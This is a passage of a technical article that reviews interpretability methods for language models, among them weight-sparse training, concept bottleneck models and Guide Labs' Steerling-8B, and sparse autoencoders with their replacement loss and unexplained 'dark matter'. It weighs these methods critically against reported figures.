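| Sparse training from the start | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out GPT-2's original training, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has a dense model. The result does suggest that much of the computation in sparse training goes into finding good weights, since starting from a dense model produces equally good ones with less additional training. But these models are only about 68% sparse, while OpenAI's sparsest models are 99.9% sparse. Yan and colleagues also warn against assuming that each unit between the two sparse matrices is monosemantic. They have tried the method on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

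Gao and colleagues say it is a challenge to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Attempts to train larger models that are sparse from the start have set a smaller share of their weights to zero. Sheng and Fu's models have 416 million weights, of which 25–90% are zero, leaving roughly 40 to 310 million nonzero. These models learned nine kinds of short logical proof, a much narrower subject than Python code. The 75% sparse models were accurate when all the proofs had a similar format. Accuracy fell when the training data included more varied formats, most clearly at 75% sparsity.

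## Language models that predict through named concepts

Sparse weights make a network easier to trace, but people still have to work out what each unit stands for. With a concept bottleneck, researchers write the list of concepts first, then train the model to predict through it. In their survey of interpretable architectures, Gao and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues.

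One part of the model turns the input into a score for each concept, and a second part, often a weighted sum, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. If training succeeds, every unit in the bottleneck is monosemantic and already has a name.

In the mouse's task, if the list contains only "strawberry on the breath" and "strawberry on the ground", no weighted sum of the two scores can determine when the mouse should eat, so someone has to add "the fruit matches the breath" to the list. According to the survey, bottlenecks often lower accuracy because they discard useful information that the list doesn't cover.

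### Information that leaks through the scores

Networks often avoid this loss by encoding extra information in a concept's score, which researchers call leakage. This is possible because the score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". It could do this by giving young people 0.9 if the team's name is in the picture and 0.8 if it isn't. The score is still right about age, but the unit has become polysemantic, which defeats the purpose of tying it to one concept.

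*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model that passed on its exact score for each concept still classified the examples accurately. When it could pass on only a yes or no for each concept, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept label reveals. But low leakage doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

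*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its bottleneck can substantially hurt performance. Many designs therefore add a bypass, an unlabelled channel that carries information the concepts miss. The performance of such a model is weak evidence of how much named concepts limit it unless one knows how much of that performance depends on the bypass.

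### A few concepts beside an unlabelled layer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built language models with and without a bypass. Those without a bypass classify texts using 208 to 476 concepts suggested by ChatGPT. On four datasets, their accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and it was higher on two of the four.

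This required correcting the concept labels. Without the correction, accuracy was 1 to 5 points below the ordinary model's. ChatGPT had suggested concepts separately for each class, and the correction sets a concept's label to zero in every text from another class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about prices is labeled as not containing it. The unit then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review".

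When Sun and colleagues switched this unit off, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of them described something as overpriced. The other 21% could be that model's errors, but they would also be expected if the unit carried some general negativity. The correction may therefore have improved accuracy by making the concepts less pure.

A short list of concepts can't determine the next word of a text, so the models that generate text also let information reach the output without passing through the concepts. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a concept layer beside an unlabelled layer, both of which feed the output. The concepts were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology news. To stop the unlabelled layer from making the concepts redundant, the researchers trained a classifier to detect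 the concepts in that layer, and trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance.

They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the generated text matched it. They also had the original Llama 3 rate the fluency of the text by its perplexity, where lower is better:

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
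| Text matches the concept | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Same, without the classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Removing information about the concepts from the unlabelled layer made the concepts much more effective at controlling the model's output. Perplexity was worse on three of the four datasets, but Sun and colleagues consider the increase harmless because text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of about 500. This test doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning, however. The model also had at most 14 named concepts, so nearly everything it knows about language still has to pass through the unlabelled layer. The experiment shows that a model can represent a few named concepts separately with little loss of fluency, which is much easier than naming most of what it represents.

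### How Steerling-8B works

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 technical report from the company Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model has 33,732 supervised concepts, which came with names, and 101,196 "unknown" concepts that it learned during training.

An automatic system called Atlas compiled the list of concept names and labelled the training text passage by passage. In a pilot study of 100 concepts, people who saw only the words most typical of each concept found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. When people rated possible names without knowing their source, names from Atlas scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people scored 3.50.

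Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept module sits between the transformer and the output. It takes the transformer's final state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and writes it as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the supervised concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is, u is the same sum for the discovered concepts, and ε is the residual. Each token's score depends linearly on k + u + ε, so it splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

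Training adds three terms to the usual loss:

- The concept loss compares the supervised concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct supervised concepts.
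- The independence loss penalizes correlations between k and u, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Training often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels to limit leakage. Phasing out this replacement entirely in a smaller test model did not change performance, but the concepts' directions matched their names much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

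Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original h. The finished model's output is therefore the same as if h had bypassed the module. Only the extra losses and the random removal of the residual during training push the model to use the concepts. The split would be exact even with random concept directions, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts matter.

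The module's 134,928 directions have to overlap because they share 4,096 dimensions, about 33 directions per dimension. Guide Labs writes that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction", since each concept has its own direction, but these directions don't have separate dimensions, even though many are named.

### Better with scale, but at what cost?

In the August version of the report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state that interpretability "scales with capability rather than against it" across three orders of magnitude of compute. But larger models could become more capable and interpretable and still be less capable than ordinary models of the same size. Wider weight-sparse transformers also improved in both respects, but still required a great deal of compute. Guide Labs itself describes the performance penalty from the concepts as a small, fixed offset.

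Four measures support the claim that interpretability improves. All of them got better with compute in small models, and Guide Labs extrapolated the trends to Steerling, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these:

| Measure | Better when | Predicted for Steerling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting supervised concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between supervised and discovered concepts | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
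| Share of output scores from concepts | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top tokens (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The predictions were good, although the fitted trends explain only 50–73% of the variation among the small models. More training didn't always help. During Steerling's main training run, the detection error dropped early and then crept up, and the dependence between the two kinds of concept rose sharply in the final third. A later training phase with a revised loss partly reversed that rise.

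Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept module to measure how much it hurts performance. The comparison is well designed because the models share their data, transformer designs and training settings, and the compute budgets include the module's extra parameters. But training used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the models without concepts and 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ for those with them, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. The claim of three orders of magnitude depends on Steerling, which has no counterpart without concepts.

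In these experiments, the gap in loss narrowed as compute increased. With compute C, the loss of next-token models fell as C^−0.060 without concepts and C^−0.070 with them. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Each tenfold increase in compute would therefore lower the loss of the concept models by an extra 2% for next-token models and 4% for diffusion models. If that continued, the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

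Guide Labs doesn't claim this. It attributes the steeper slopes to the smallest concept models being overloaded by the long list of concepts. The smallest transformer has 9.2 million parameters, and the module brings the total to 82.8 million. At Steerling's size, the module is about 4% of the parameters. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect a modest penalty in large models, but they don't show how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

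The benchmark results can't fill this gap, because the other models differ in data, architecture and compute. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
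| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the mean of the others. It is ahead of only Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and only because of GSM8K, though Guide Labs says it is ahead of models with comparable budgets. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in a final training phase that included a lot of mathematics. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is ten points ahead of Steerling with about twice the compute.

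The concepts may not have caused this deficit. Guide Labs reports that it hid too many tokens late in the main run, which damaged the model's general knowledge, and that the data contained too little mathematics and code. Separating these causes would require comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way but without the module.

### How much remains without a name

An earlier version of the design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module that passes only k + u to the output, so every prediction has to go through concepts. At three model sizes, average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without this module.

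In the June report, however, when Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, its loss stayed well above that of the same model with one. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test where guessing scores 25%, the model without the residual scored about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

The two results may be compatible. To save memory, the newer design builds all the discovered concepts from 256 directions, although the test model's state has 2,304 dimensions. Without a residual, most of what the supervised concepts miss has to fit into those 256 directions. In another test, removing this restriction raised the concepts' share of the output scores from about 80% to 90%. Some of the harm may therefore come from compressing the discovered concepts rather than from predicting through concepts.

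The residual accounts for the remaining 12.4% of the finished Steerling's output scores. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but training had also removed the residual at random, which prepared the model to work without it.

The concepts' share of 87.6% is also less informative than it looks, because it adds up the sizes of contributions regardless of sign, including those that cancel out. If the supervised concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 9/10, but their net contribution is 1, half of the final score of 2.

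More importantly, the figure combines supervised and discovered concepts, and three quarters of the concepts had no name during training. Guide Labs has since identified some of them in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages, but naming concepts afterward is the same kind of work as interpreting features found after training. Steerling's performance could depend heavily on concepts that nobody has named.

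Even the supervised concepts didn't always work as their names suggest. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The final training phase, which included some steering practice, raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Most of the gain probably came from the rest of that phase, because in a shorter test run the score was 1.24 with the practice and 1.21 without it. To test more strictly how much named concepts limit the model, researchers could remove both the residual and the discovered concepts, then measure its remaining performance.

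## Separating features after training

Developers have to build concept layers, sparse weights or expert routing into a model before or during training. More often, researchers leave a trained model unchanged and train a second model to separate the features mixed together in its activity. This second model is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for one feature.

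If a language model's loss increases when it runs on the rewritten activity, the increase indicates how much of the original code the dictionary failed to capture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder receives a layer's activity x and computes:

- z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), the activity of its units, one for each direction in the dictionary.
- x̂ = W_d z + b_d, the reconstruction. Column dᵢ of W_d is the direction that belongs to unit i.

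Training leaves the language model unchanged. It minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes total activity, which pushes most units to zero on any one input.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1 and no biases, there are several ways to write the activity (3, 4):

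| Active units | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 3, z₂ = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| z₃ = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| z₃ = 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last row is the best possible solution. It uses only one unit, but the reconstruction is 10% too small because lower activity reduces the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active units. If the encoder's weights equal the three directions, the units receive 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the third unit stays active, and the reconstruction is exact.

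Both methods favor d₃ even if the model uses d₁ and d₂ as separate features that happen to occur together. Something similar happens in real dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a unit in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but doesn't activate on "short". The unit for "short" has absorbed the first-letter information, so anyone relying on the first unit's label would miss this case.

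### Millions of directions for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the penalized objective on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| Directions | Inactive over 10 million tokens | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
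| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One direction responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic did not disclose the layer's width, so the number of directions per dimension is unknown.

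### Replacement loss as lost training compute

To test a dictionary, researchers run the language model up to one layer, replace that layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and then run the remaining layers. In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million directions. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same result looks much better on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the layer's activity to zero. The dictionary recovered 98.2% on this measure, but zeroing the activity raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing the activity raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, a dictionary that scored 98.2% would still leave a loss of 2.18, and a difference of 0.18 is large for a language model.

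*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports newer measurements from nine open models. Replacing the activity of one layer raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24. For Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 2.967 to 3.205, slightly above the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The replacement therefore raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B to about that of a model trained with one-fifth of its compute.

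Pythia-6.9B is a much smaller model than GPT-4, and its dictionary had only 16,384 directions, so its loss of four-fifths, compared with nine-tenths for GPT-4, doesn't show that dictionaries have improved. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

The result also depends on which layer's activations are replaced. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Reconstructions preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and gradually better after that. Allowing more active directions generally improved performance but hardly changed the share of variance explained.

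These figures could overestimate or underestimate how much capacity a model would lose through monosemantic training. They could be too high because the later layers weren't trained on reconstructed activity, and a model trained with a sparse code from the start might adapt to it. They could be too low because each figure is for a single layer, and errors would probably accumulate if every layer's activity were replaced by a reconstruction.

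### Evidence that dictionaries are too small or badly trained

Better dictionaries might close the gap. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a complete map of a leading model's concepts may take billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own direction, and that most of the directions in their largest dictionary went unused. Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million directions by changing how training starts and adding a term to the loss.

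Delisle and Tan found another fault in the usual way of training dictionaries. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large values put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so a dictionary can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

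Removing this dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction reduced the increase in loss by up to 44% with the same number of active units. Such a large gain from a simple change suggests that existing dictionaries are far from the best possible. But the error outside that direction fell by 33.9% in the Qwen model and by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested, so this fault explains only part of what dictionaries miss.

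Dictionary training may also stop too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained several dictionaries from different random starting points on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Training seemed finished after about 20 passes through the data, when the reconstruction error levelled off, but the dictionaries' directions were then no more alike than random ones. They kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes.

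Sparse autoencoders can miss most features even when their dictionaries are large enough to hold them all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial data that combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at once. They gave each dictionary 3,200 directions and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found 7–9% of the features and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the features found were among the most common.

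When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active units across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200. This activity consisted entirely of sparse features, so a large unexplained remainder in a real model doesn't prove that any of it can't be separated. Some of the missing variance may come from interference, which limits how accurately any encoder of this kind can read 20 features from 100 dimensions.

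### Dark matter

The other explanation is that part of a model's computation is not made up of sparse parts with one meaning each. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, and that a curve levelling off above zero fits this decline much better than one falling to zero. They suggest that some activity may have little structure, like random noise. Results from Shi and colleagues make this plausible, since doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 16% for GPT-2's activity but only about 3% for random noise.

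Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries leave out. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of variance followed 0.186 + 2.708n^−0.317, where n is the number of directions. The formula gives:

| Directions | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 131,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% |

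The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the measured dictionaries. If the trend continued, a dictionary with a thousand times as many directions would capture only about three more percentage points of the variance.

Engels and colleagues then used a linear map to predict each error from the original activity, and it accounted for about half of the error. Missing features would produce linearly predictable errors. If the dictionary has no direction for a feature, the error points along that feature's direction whenever the feature is present, and a linear readout can often detect the feature in the activity. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries capture features that smaller ones miss.

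The part that the linear map could not predict, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the number of directions grew by several orders of magnitude, with the number of active directions fixed. A slower but more accurate way of choosing which directions to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed this part. The researchers also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its directions were somewhat harder to interpret.

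The unpredictable part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its own size, so it isn't harmless noise. In some other layers, it did shrink a little as dictionaries grew. Shi and colleagues also caution that a curve levelling off under the current training method doesn't prove that every method would hit the same limit.

Some features don't fit single directions well. Shi and colleagues cite a model that tracks how many characters it has written by moving its activity along a curve. A dictionary can approximate the curve with many directions, one for each short stretch. This may reconstruct the activity accurately, but it splits one feature into many.

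Both explanations are probably partly right. The effects of better training show that current figures overstate how much of the model can't be described sparsely. However, the part that stays constant is a reason to doubt that increasing size alone will close the gap.

### Partly random dictionaries

A dictionary might also score well without having found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with dictionaries whose directions started at random and had to stay close to where they started, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on real language models:

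| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a unit's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others unchanged | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still shape the features, because a cosine of 0.8 lets it determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, and the encoder could learn freely. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Chance also helps, since a few of the 73,728 units will match almost any concept researchers test.

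Korznikov and colleagues present this as a problem with the tests rather than with sparse autoencoders. More demanding tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. In one described by Shi and colleagues, researchers tried to control how GPT-2 completes a sentence by changing a few units, and fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The description test is also part of the evidence that MoE-X and other models built to be interpretable have clear features. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a unit corresponds to something the model uses, whether the unit belongs to a dictionary or to the model itself.

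### A full-strength model with an approximate explanation

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model's capacity intact, because people can study the reconstruction while the original activity continues through the network. The replacement loss affects the model's output only if someone substitutes the reconstruction for the original activity. The bridges between dense and weight-sparse models have the same advantage.

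The drawbacks of separating features after training are that the explanation is incomplete and that it needs many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 131,072 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B with 4,096 dimensions. The encoder and decoder of that dictionary have about 1.07 billion weights together, so dictionaries of this size for all 32 layers would have 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model. Shi and colleagues note that Google's set of more than 400 dictionaries for Gemma 2 took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

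Explaining how a model computes its answer is harder than describing one layer. Shi and colleagues summarize work at Anthropic that traces paths from the input to the output through 10 million sparse units in an 18-layer model. About 61% of the paths, weighted by strength, did not pass through the terms that stand for unexplained error. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged the explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

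Chess models allow a rough comparison between dictionaries fitted after training and models trained for interpretability. The best dictionaries in the work that Shi and colleagues review scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction. MoE-X's own neurons scored 0.428 and 0.840, although the underlying chess models differed. Linear readouts trained with labels scored 0.98 on both measures using the same activity as the dictionaries, so the dictionaries missed much of what the model represented.
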